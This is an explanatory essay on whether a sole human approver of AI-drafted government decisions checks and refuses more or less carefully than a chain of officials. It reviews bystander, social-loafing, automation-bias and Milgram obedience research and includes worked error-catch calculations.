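# Whether a sole human approver of AI work feels more responsible than a chain of officials

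## The two predictions and the comparison that would test them

Public agencies have long split consequential decisions among a *chain of officials*. One official gathers the facts, another reviews the proposal, and a third may have to agree before anything happens. As AI systems take over the gathering and drafting, an agency can run the same process with one person, who receives a finished proposal and approves or rejects it. This *sole approver* is the only person who must agree before an action prepared by a machine takes effect. Psychologists, engineers and lawyers have each studied parts of this change, and they disagree about whether the remaining person examines the work more carefully or less.

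The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) describes how a chain of officials in New York City then decided whether to stop a welfare payment. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified first had to discuss the doubt with the recipient. If the doubt remained, the caseworker recommended termination to a unit supervisor. A supervisor who agreed wrote to the recipient with the reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record. If the recipient asked, payment stopped only once that official had agreed too. The Court found the procedure unconstitutional because the recipient could not appear before the reviewing official or question adverse witnesses.

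Now suppose an AI system analyses the file, applies the rules and drafts the termination letter, and one official approves it. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI tools that analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems.

### What each prediction claims

The *undiluted-responsibility prediction* is that a sole approver will feel more responsible than any one member of the chain did, because no supervisor or lawyer will reread the file and catch mistakes. That feeling will lead the approver to open the file, test the reasons in the draft, find more of the errors and refuse sooner when something is wrong.

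The *deference prediction* is that the approver will accept the AI's work with less scrutiny and let its errors through. The AI's draft arrives complete, with a finding, reasons and a letter. The approver reads this draft instead of the file a caseworker would have read, and so learns mainly what the AI selected. The approver can agree with a click, but disagreeing requires an investigation and probably an explanation to a manager.

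The two predictions conflict over checking and refusal, but not necessarily over feelings of responsibility, because an approver could defer to the draft and still feel fully responsible for the decision. In a stronger version of the deference prediction, the approver would both check less and feel less responsible. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* examines how far people can offload responsibility for a decision's consequences onto an adviser, and the stronger version depends on a machine's draft allowing this too.

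### The psychology behind the predictions

The undiluted-responsibility prediction rests on *diffusion of responsibility*, the weakening of each person's sense of duty when others share the task. Darley and Latané gave the classic demonstration in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of them began to stammer, asked for help and choked as if having an epileptic seizure. Each student believed that either nobody else, one other person or four other people could hear it. The students could not tell over the intercom what anyone else was doing.

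Of the students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85 percent reported it before the voice cut out. The share fell to 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 percent among those who thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but the pattern was strong.

The experiment is better evidence about how people act than about how they feel. Darley and Latané timed how fast students left the room and inferred from those times that students felt less responsible when they believed others were listening. Afterwards they gave the students a checklist of thoughts they might have had, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who had believed others were listening said this made no difference to what they did. Officials also differ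 from these students because they have an assigned duty and have to give a signature.

The chance that anyone acts at all also matters a good deal to people designing an approval step. Each student in a larger group was less likely to act, but a larger group had more people who might. If each of *n* people acts independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the rates above, a victim had about an 85 percent chance of help before the voice cut out, whether one, two or five people were listening. Help came sooner, however, when there was only one bystander. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one bystander had about a 50 percent chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance.

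If three officials each catch 40 percent of errors independently, together they catch 78 percent, and a sole approver would have to be nearly twice as good as any one of them to match the chain. Real officials are rarely independent, since a supervisor who sees the caseworker's recommendation may trust it, so a real chain probably catches fewer errors than this calculation implies. Even so, a sole approver can catch more errors than any one official in the chain and still miss more than the chain did.

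*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, a supervisor might skim a termination file because a lawyer will read it next. The effect may also occur when people monitor machines, and *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tests whether it cancels the benefit of adding a second human monitor to an automated system.

The deference prediction draws on *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. An approver makes an *omission error* by missing something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a disability that exempts a recipient from a work requirement. An approver makes a *commission error* by following a wrong machine instruction despite contrary information, for example by signing a draft that accuses the recipient of hiding a job after finding the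 payslip she sent in. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research in which automation bias appears even when the decision officially belongs to a person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to stay alert to this bias, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026).

### Four cases instead of two

Replacing a chain of officials with a sole approver of AI work changes both the number of people involved and who prepares the work. If mistakes then rise, a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the missing colleagues or the AI's draft caused the increase.

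New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development is an example of how easily this happens. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association complains that the ministry has lost hundreds of staff while speeding up its use of automated decisions to notify people of benefit changes. The association, a trade union with jobs to defend, predicts more mistakes. That may not happen, but even if it does, error figures alone won't show whether the cause was the staff cuts, the automation or the hurried law change, which the union also blames.

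Separating the causes takes four arrangements.

| | Human preparation | Machine preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **Several humans** | *Human chain*: a caseworker prepares the termination, and a supervisor and a lawyer review it | *Machine-fed chain*: a machine drafts the termination, and a supervisor and a lawyer review it |
| **One human** | *Lone official*: one person investigates, writes and decides | *Sole approver*: a machine drafts the termination, and one person approves it |

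Comparing the human chain with the lone official isolates the effect of removing colleagues when people prepare the work, and comparing the machine-fed chain with the sole approver isolates it when a machine does. Comparing the lone official with the sole approver, or the human chain with the machine-fed chain, isolates the effect of machine preparation. An agency that modernises in one step can compare only the human chain and the sole approver, which differ in both respects.

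Invented figures show why all four arrangements are useful. If each arrangement reviews 100 files with a known fault, the human chain might catch 60 of the faults, the lone official 50, the machine-fed chain 45 and the sole approver 40. Removing colleagues reduces the number of faults caught by 10 when humans prepare the work but by only 5 when a machine does, so the two changes interact. The sole approver makes up part of the loss, as the undiluted-responsibility prediction would suggest, but still catches the fewest faults. With figures for only the human chain and the sole approver, an agency would see a drop of 20 and could blame all of it on the machine.

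Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals comes close to a comparison between a lone official and a sole approver. A referee now hears the evidence and writes the decision. Under the new process, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, an AI tool drafts the ruling and the referee must sign it. The match is imperfect because the new process involves two state workers, but the main change is who prepares the ruling. The agency expects the tool to do in five minutes what now takes between ten minutes and several hours, with another 10 to 30 minutes for human review. Its contract with Google requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times in ten. If the tool only just met this standard, one in ten of the rulings sent to the referee would be wrong, and the state would depend on the referee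 to catch them.

Even this comparison is confounded, because a lone official who writes a decision, unlike a sole approver, learns the file by working through it. Some of the difference between them would come from receiving a finished draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it. An experimenter could address this by giving two groups the same draft and telling one that a clerk wrote it and the other that an AI did. But the clerk would be a second human who might share the responsibility, so the experimenter would also need to compare both groups with officials who write the decision from scratch.

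### Feeling responsible, checking and refusing

"Taking responsibility" can mean at least three things in this setting, and each needs its own measurement.

*Felt responsibility* is how responsible a person reports feeling, usually on a numerical scale. It differs from legal liability and from blame by others, so neither establishes how responsible the person feels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI system that services loans. Under European and Indian data-protection law, the organisation remains accountable for the accounts that the system freezes, whatever the reviewer signed. The reviewer may still be blamed, becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person positioned to absorb responsibility for a system's failure without the authority or information to prevent it.

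*Checking* covers both effort, such as the time spent and the documents opened, and results, meaning the errors caught. An approver can put in effort without catching any errors, for example by spending an hour on the wrong pages.

*Refusal* means declining to approve an action after recognising that it is wrong. An approver who signs a bad termination has failed at refusing only if they noticed the fault; otherwise, they have failed at checking. A count of rejected drafts doesn't separate these failures, which call for different remedies.

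A person can feel highly responsible and still fail to act effectively. Darley and Latané saw this in the students who never reported the seizure. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked whether the victim was all right, and they seemed, if anything, more upset than the students who had gone for help. An approver faces other obstacles. Someone with 300 proposals to review in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, however responsible they feel. The approver may also lack the skill to spot the fault, or may believe that reading a fluent draft carefully is enough to check it. An approver who does find the fault may have no power to stop the action, or may expect to get in trouble for delaying it.

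People can also perform well while feeling little responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch over a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left each person six, four, two or only one of the possible actions to choose from. People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also decided faster and more accurately, because in the scored rounds the AI system always left the right action available. Their accuracy therefore depended on the AI system being right. Participants could reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because refusing could not save the drone.

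Making someone officially responsible may not improve checking either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu found no gain in accuracy among physicians told that they bore full responsibility, but did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

So both predictions can hold for the same person. Losing colleagues may make an approver feel more responsible, which is the first step of the undiluted-responsibility prediction, while being given a finished draft leads the approver to scrutinize the work less, as in the deference prediction. The approver would then worry more but catch fewer errors than before. Feeling responsible may also increase checking while the finished draft reduces it, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

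### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to cover all four cases and measure felt responsibility in each. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) comes nearest. Its 399 participants played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. The decider could take 6 units and leave the recipient 1, or choose a split that gave everyone 5. In one version, a single person decided. In another, two people chose separately, and the selfish split took effect only if both picked it. In the third, a computer replaced the second person and picked the selfish split as often as people had in earlier sessions.

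People who decided alone rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided with another human. That fits the undiluted-responsibility prediction. However, people who decided with a computer gave ratings only about 2 points lower than those with a human partner, a difference well within the margin of error. If working with a machine dilutes responsibility as much as working with a colleague does, a sole human approver of AI work may feel no more responsible than someone who shares the decision with a colleague. Selfish choices were rarest among people deciding alone and most common among human pairs, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

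The PsyPost news report *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes similar evidence. In an experiment, people felt less responsible for stopping an expanding shape on a screen when a virtual partner could also stop it.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They asked people to imagine approving bank loans with either a human colleague or an AI system, and then to imagine that an audit had held the team responsible for discriminatory lending. People paired with the AI system took more of the responsibility on themselves (48 points out of 100, compared with 41 for those paired with a human). In two further studies that put participants in the same position, the gap was about 10 points. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI system as less free to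 choose than a colleague, so more of the responsibility falls to the human.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured responsibility differently. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked about it before anyone knew the outcome of a real choice about money. Nyilasy and colleagues asked after an imagined failure, on a scale that made people divide responsibility between themselves and a partner. An approver might feel little extra responsibility while signing and much more once an auditor questions the decision, but only what the approver feels while signing can improve the check. Nyilasy and colleagues also had no group working alone, so their results cannot show whether an AI partner dilutes responsibility compared with having no partner.

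In all these experiments the machine works alongside people. It votes, stands ready to press a button, or helps handle loans, and nobody has to inspect a draft it wrote. None of the experiments includes a chain of officials reviewing a machine's work, which an agency would need to examine before deciding whether to keep the supervisor and the lawyer after automating the caseworker's job.

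## Measuring what removing colleagues does

Human-factors researchers have compared operators working alone and in pairs with the same machine. Participants flew simulated aircraft or ran simulated chemical plants, and the machine announced events or diagnosed faults instead of drafting letters. The experiments still show what happens to checking when a colleague is removed and the machine keeps preparing the work, which is the difference between a chain of officials reviewing a machine's work and a sole approver.

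*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one such experiment, in which 144 students worked as 48 solo operators and 48 two-person crews in a flight simulation. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. The instructions warned that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map never did. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, so each operator or crew could make up to six omission errors and six commission errors. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

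Two independent observers should have done much better. If one person misses 31 percent of the unannounced events, the average rate here, both members of an independent pair would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. The design may explain part of the shortfall. Only the crew's "pilot" pressed buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to get the pilot to act. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Skitka counted the crews' errors but did not record how closely each member watched the gauges, so it is unclear whether crew members watched less carefully because they had a partner or watched carefully and failed to use what they saw.

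Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Participants who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction reliably helped. None of the training reduced omission errors.

### How a partner changes each person's checking

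In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded what each person actually checked. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, did three tasks at once in a simulated control room. In one task, an automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants could verify the diagnosis by opening two readings of raw data. If they did nothing for five seconds, the case disappeared and another soon replaced it. They saw 144 cases in about 48 minutes.

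Some participants worked alone. The researchers introduced the others to a partner at the next desk and told them that both would monitor the same system and that only their joint performance would count. Partitions kept the partners from seeing each other's screens.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 cases, while people with a partner fully checked 84.56, about a quarter fewer. The gap grew during the session because people working alone checked slightly more as they went on and people with a partner checked slightly less.

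The automation in this experiment never failed, so Cymek and colleagues could count checks but not caught errors. Other experiments with similar tasks included failures. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013) found that people who believed they had a partner were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek found that each person working with a partner detected 25 percent fewer failures than a person working alone. Two partners together detected no more failures than one person working alone.

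That loss disappeared when Cymek told people with partners to expect feedback on their own performance after the session. They then checked and detected failures about as well as solo operators did, and pairs began to outperform individuals. A colleague's presence therefore seems to weaken checking only when a joint result hides who did the work. An agency that keeps its supervisor and its lawyer could record which faults each caught and missed, and tell them.

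These findings support the undiluted-responsibility prediction about behaviour, since people checked more when they were alone. The evidence about feelings is weaker. Cymek and colleagues asked participants in the 2016 experiment how far they agreed, on a four-point scale, that they had been solely responsible for the monitoring task. The median answer was 4 among solo operators and 1.5 among people with partners, which mainly shows that participants understood the arrangement. Solo operators checked about a third more cases than people with partners, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how liable or motivated they said they had felt. A study with 36 people and a four-point scale could easily miss a moderate difference in these feelings.

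Cymek and colleagues take an explanation from the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams that doesn't require any change in felt responsibility. On this account, people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect the effort to matter. One diligent person can check everything in the control-room task, so a second person may reasonably suspect that their own checks are redundant. A sole approver has no colleague to rely on, but still has a reason to think a check unnecessary if the machine is nearly always right.

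### When several checkers beat one

How far can each member of a chain slacken before a solo checker does better? Suppose a solo checker catches a share *p* of the faults, and each of *n* independent checkers in a chain catches a share *q*. Any one of them can stop the action. By the same formula as for the bystanders, the chain wins when

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ > *p*.

Rearranging gives the break-even point, the share each member must catch for the chain to match the solo checker:

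*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

| Share a solo checker catches | Share each of two checkers must catch to match | Share each of three checkers must catch to match |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 16% |
| 78% | 53% | 40% |
| 95% | 78% | 63% |

The middle row uses the solo rate from the 2016 experiment and counts each checked case as a caught fault. Solo operators checked 78% of the cases. Each person with a partner checked 59%, which is above the break-even point of 53%. Under the rule, a pair should check 83% of the cases. At least one partner actually checked 125 of the 144 cases on average, or 87%.

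The table also shows that slackening does the most damage when a solo checker would already catch most faults. If a solo checker would catch only 40 percent of faults, two colleagues can each let their performance fall by almost half before they catch no more together than the solo checker would. A fall of less than a fifth is enough to cancel the second colleague's contribution when a solo checker would catch 95 percent. An agency loses most by removing colleagues from work in which any one official misses many faults.

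This makes the result from *Redundant Automation Monitoring* harder to interpret. If each partner catches 25 percent fewer failures than a solo operator, and the partners miss failures independently, the pair should still catch more than a solo operator whose detection rate is below about 89 percent. Cymek's pairs did not catch more. Solo operators may have been close to perfect, partners may have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

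The pair total from 2016 also suffers from a small sample. Pairs checked 125 cases and solo operators 112.28, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .18, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 18 percent of the time if pairs and individuals really performed alike). Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person, but their data are also compatible with a large benefit. The reported test implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 fewer checks per pair to about 31 more, and 31 more would mean that pairs checked practically everything. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because there were only nine pairs if half the participants had partners, and the analysis appears to have counted each pair's score twice.

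The number of cases that nobody checked gives a different impression from the number of checks. Solo operators left about 32 cases unchecked, and pairs left 19, or 40 percent fewer. That difference would matter a great deal to an agency worried about wrongful terminations, but a larger experiment is needed to establish whether it is real.

The break-even rule depends heavily on the assumption that a fault one checker misses is no more likely than any other fault to escape the next checker. Real faults vary in difficulty, and this alone breaks the assumption. Suppose half the faults in a set of termination files are obvious, so that any official catches 90 percent of them, while the other half are obscure and any official catches 10 percent. Each official catches 50 percent overall, and the rule predicts that two will catch 75 percent. They actually catch 59 percent, because the second official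 mostly catches the obvious faults that the first has already caught. Independence can also fail when two officials read the same AI draft. If the draft leaves out a payslip and neither official opens the file, neither can notice the omission.

Adding people can also reduce everyone's effort. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15 percent. On that assumption, crews of two or three outperform one person, but larger crews do worse and eventually fall below the solo operator. For example, suppose a solo checker catches 90 percent of faults, and each extra colleague lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percent of that solo rate. Two people would together catch 94 percent, three 95 percent, four 93 percent and five only 89 percent. The 15 percent is assumed, not measured, but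 the example shows why a long chain is not necessarily safe.

### Checking after someone else

Partners in the control-room experiments worked at the same time, whereas officials in a chain work in sequence, and each usually sees what the previous one decided. In the welfare procedure that the Supreme Court described in *Goldberg*, for example, the supervisor began with the caseworker's recommendation.

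Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested whether seeing an earlier verdict affects how much people check. In two experiments, participants controlled the quality of simulated chemical products while handling two other tasks. Some did the quality control alone, and others shared it as either the first or the second checker. One experiment used a *blinded check*, in which the second checker does not see the first checker's verdict, and neither checker reduced their effort. In the other, second checkers saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner and verified far less than people working alone, but they did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. First checkers, whose verdicts a partner would see, did not reduce their effort. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

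*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) repeated the comparison with a single, harder task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E among noise and misleading Fs. They sharpened small areas by moving the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of each image they examined and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E.

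Under blinded conditions, a solo inspector found 40 percent of the targets and a pair found 71 percent. The break-even formula predicts about 64 percent for two independent people performing at the solo rate. The partners individually found 50 and 46 percent, slightly more than the solo inspectors. Two independent people with those rates would find 73 percent, so the pairs' surplus over the 64 percent prediction doesn't mean that the partners complemented each other unusually well. Nothing in the results suggests that having a partner reduced anyone's effort.

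In Cymek's other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that had supposedly come from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped, although targets kept appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds, a significant difference. Solo inspectors spent 7.6 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either. First inspectors taking extra care over work that a colleague would see may therefore explain the gap as much as second inspectors relaxing. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine remaining targets and solo inspectors found 3.21, again not a significant difference.

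Seeing a partner's verdict thus reduced checking sharply in one laboratory task and only slightly, if at all, in another. Cymek suggests that competing tasks may explain the difference, since people doing three tasks at once have more reason to put less effort into one that a partner has already done. Most officials who approve files also have other work to do. In interviews, nurses who double-check medicine doses describe deferring to colleagues in a similar way, and researchers have begun to look for loafing in people who work with robots.

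How reliable the earlier checker seems also matters. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied people, mostly trainees, who look for flaws in metal parts without cutting them open. In her first experiment, 29 people examined ultrasound images of parts of copper canisters meant for disposing of spent nuclear fuel. Each person did the job twice, once alone and once believing that a colleague would repeat the inspection afterwards. They did not slacken when they expected a second inspection, although Bertović had predicted that they would. They missed about one of the 37 flaws in both conditions. They measured five flaws wrongly when working alone and six when expecting a colleague, a difference small enough to be chance.

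This agrees with Cymek and Manzey, whose first checkers also kept up their effort, but the test was not demanding. Participants missed only one flaw in 37, which left little room for an effect on detection to show. Bertović also points out that participants who did the same job twice in one session may have repeated what they did the first time.

Her other experiment gave 55 people a colleague's completed report to check. The report contained 13 errors: three missed flaws, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Bertović told some participants that the colleague had long experience, expecting this to make them less careful, but it made no detectable difference. Participants noticed the errors and judged their own work better than the colleague's. They missed fewer flaws and raised fewer false alarms than the colleague, but made just as many measuring errors. Nobody in this experiment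 worked alone, so the results cannot show whether people are more careful with a visibly fallible colleague than with none.

Bertović also describes an experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997) in which students checked transcripts for errors. Those who believed they were working with a reliable partner or system made more mistakes than those working alone or with a less reliable one. Together, these studies suggest people adjust their checking to the quality of the work they see. This is sensible when they judge that quality correctly, but it leaves a chain vulnerable to rare errors. A supervisor who has read two hundred sound recommendations from the same caseworker has good reason to skim the next one, and may miss a mistake the caseworker also missed.

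Blinding the supervisor removes this problem, but the supervisor then has to go through the whole file again, which takes about as much work as the original investigation. A second opinion also produces more false alarms. Cymek's blinded pairs marked 3.0 wrong spots on average, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors. For a welfare agency, a false alarm means refusing to approve a correct draft. If each official wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound drafts and any one of them can stop the process, three officials judging independently will stop 14 percent of sound drafts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm delay does and on who bears the loss when a bad draft goes through.

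### Refusing from different places in a chain

In all these experiments, participants had no reason to keep quiet about a fault they found, but officials sometimes do. A caseworker may know that a termination is wrong and pass it on anyway, because a manager wants it done and someone else will sign. The best-known evidence on refusal comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public as "teachers" and had an experimenter tell them to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many teachers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

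Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment, which *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compared. In the standard version, the participant acted as the teacher, pressed the switch and could hear the learner cry out from the next room, and 25 of 40 people went to the end. In another version, the participant only read out the questions while an actor posing as a second teacher pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 went to the end. Haslam and colleagues found that this indirectness had an effect of its own after they accounted for the other differences between versions.

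Kilham and Mann (1974) made some participants *transmitters*, who passed on the order to give shocks, and others *executants*, who carried it out. Transmitters were more likely than executants to continue to the end. The transmitter's job resembles that of an official in the middle of a chain, who neither makes the policy nor sends the letter.

A sole approver resembles the person at the switch, since nothing happens until they act and no other human acts afterward. On this evidence, a caseworker who once passed on doubtful recommendations might refuse more often after becoming the only person who can approve them. But the approver may also be further from the person who suffers. Milgram's teachers obeyed less often when they were closer to the learner. Of the 40 in each condition, 26 went to the end when they could not hear the learner cry out, 16 when the learner sat in the same room, and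 12 when they had to hold the learner's hand to a metal plate. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, tested a related idea in a milder version that stopped at 150 volts. When participants only examined the learner, 4 of 40 refused to finish. The researchers expected more refusals from participants who had first taught the learner, and the results partly supported this. A caseworker who has interviewed a recipient has had similar contact, but someone approving AI drafts may have had none.

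Researchers disagree about why people obeyed. According to *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999), Milgram believed that people under a legitimate authority feel responsible to that authority but not for what it tells them to do. That would make felt responsibility central to refusal. *Working Toward the Experimenter* argues instead that participants identified with the experimenter and wanted to help achieve his goals. Other critics think participants trusted a scientific expert who assured them that the shocks were not dangerous. When Blass showed students a film of an obedient participant and asked them to rank possible explanations, they ranked the experimenter's expertise and his legitimate authority highest, almost equally. If trust in expertise explains much of the obedience, giving an approver sole responsibility will not produce refusals as long as the approver trusts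 the person or AI that prepared the draft.

The obedience experiments have other limits as evidence about officials. Milgram's participants had an experimenter beside them urging them on, whereas an approver usually has formal power to refuse, and refusing bad drafts is part of the job. Participants didn't have to search a file to find out that something was wrong, so the experiments tested whether people refuse after recognising a problem, not whether an approver would notice one. The second teacher who gave the shocks also set an example of obedience, which may have encouraged participants as much as being away from the switch did. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and Haslam and colleagues note that archival research has found troubling differences between Milgram's published accounts and what happened in the laboratory.

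Even if Milgram's rates are accurate, they don't establish that a sole approver stops more wrongful actions than a chain does, because a chain also includes someone who carries out the action. In a chain of three, two officials might pass a bad order along to a third who carries it out. If the first two each refuse 7.5 percent of the time, the third refuses 37.5 percent of the time, and they decide independently, someone will refuse in about 47 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent for a sole approver who refuses as often as the third official. But the third official has also seen two colleagues agree. When actors posing as fellow teachers pressed Milgram's participants to continue, refusals fell to 11 in 40. If the third official refuses at that rate, the chain stops the order in about 38 percent of cases, almost the same as the sole approver.

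Colleagues can also make a person more likely to refuse. In another version, two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, and the experimenter told the participant to continue without them. Only 4 of 40 did so, the lowest rate in any version in which the experimenter stayed in the room and consistently ordered stronger shocks. A sole approver has no colleagues who might refuse first, though an official in a chain may never see one refuse either.

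## Measuring what machine preparation does to the person who remains

Other experiments compare people who do a task alone and unaided with people who do it alone with a machine's help, much like comparing a lone official with a sole approver of AI work. The older experiments used cockpit alerts, and the newer ones use AI predictions and text written by language models.

### Catching what an automated aid misses

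In the same NASA report as the crew experiment, Skitka describes one in which 80 students flew the simulator individually, half of them with the automated aid. Everyone faced the same 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on the other six. Students with the aid received the same warning about its mistakes as the crews.

Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and people without it missed 0.18. General inattention can't explain the difference, because people without the aid caught nearly all of the same events. People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

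Even so, people with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for people without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails. If people gain *g* correct responses for each event the aid handles properly and lose *l* for each one it gets wrong, the aid helps as long as its failure rate is below

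*g* / (*g* + *l*).

Here *g* is about 0.13 and *l* is about 0.52, so the aid would stop helping once it got more than about 20 percent of events wrong. This threshold is rough, because people might watch the gauges more closely if the aid failed more often. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. A benefits office could become more accurate overall after adopting AI and still wrongly terminate more payments in the kinds of cases the AI handles badly.

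Participants made errors by following the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that its instructions were correct 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith in the aid does not explain the errors. An approver who knows that AI makes mistakes may still follow it when it is wrong.

Skitka also asked people with the aid how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This fits the stronger version of the deference prediction, in which approvers check less and also feel less responsible. But the correlations come from only 39 people, who answered after flying, so someone who had followed the aid throughout might have concluded only afterwards that it had taken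 over the responsibility.

The same doubt applies to another of Skitka's correlations. People who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Suspicion may have made them check, or they may have been checking anyway and so noticed more of the wrong instructions.

These experiments date from the 1990s, and participants could catch the aid's mistakes by glancing at a gauge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

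### Looking without seeing

A person can carry out every step of a check and still catch less. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults. As in Cymek's letter-search experiment, the images were blurred and students had to sharpen them with the mouse, so the researchers could track their search.

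About half the students worked alone on unmarked boards. The others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The marks were right for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects had no mark.

Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, missing 34 percent, while students working alone found 4.23, missing 15 percent. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90 percent of each board and spent about the same time searching. Their ratings of how hard they had worked, how well they had done and how responsible they had felt also did not differ significantly.

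Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. In an earlier experiment they cite, people working with an automated assistant opened the information they needed to catch its error, but missed the error and did not know what the information had been. In another, most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

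The records an agency is most likely to keep would have missed the difference between these two groups. Logs of how long each official had a file open and which documents they viewed would have shown no difference, and neither would a staff survey about effort or responsibility. The researchers found it only because they knew where the defects were. An agency can get the same kind of evidence by using *seeded errors*, which are known faults placed in the work to see whether the approver catches them.

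The final analysis included only 42 students. Cymek and colleagues chose a sample that could reliably detect only large differences between the groups, so they could have missed a moderate fall in effort or felt responsibility. The difference in defects found is also less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the robot made people worse at finding defects. A two-sided test would give about .06 or .07, just above the conventional threshold of .05.

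It is also unclear whether people are less careful when they work after a robot than when they work after a colleague. In the letter-search experiment, inspectors who had relied on a human partner's marks did almost as well as solo inspectors once the marks stopped. But that task used different images and harder targets, so the contrast may have nothing to do with who made the marks.

### When the machine leaves one choice

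An inspector with a marked circuit board still has to look for other defects, while an approver with a finished letter only has to accept or reject it. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt less responsible for a crash only when the AI left them a single action. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

Faas and colleagues arranged the last of the ten situations so that every action led to a crash, then asked participants how far they agreed that they had been responsible for it. People with two available actions still took more responsibility than people with one. Felt responsibility therefore followed the appearance of choice more than actual control over the outcome.

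An agency could therefore make approvers feel more responsible without giving them more control, for instance by adding a second option that no sensible person would pick. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they think should not count as human oversight under laws like the EU's AI Act.

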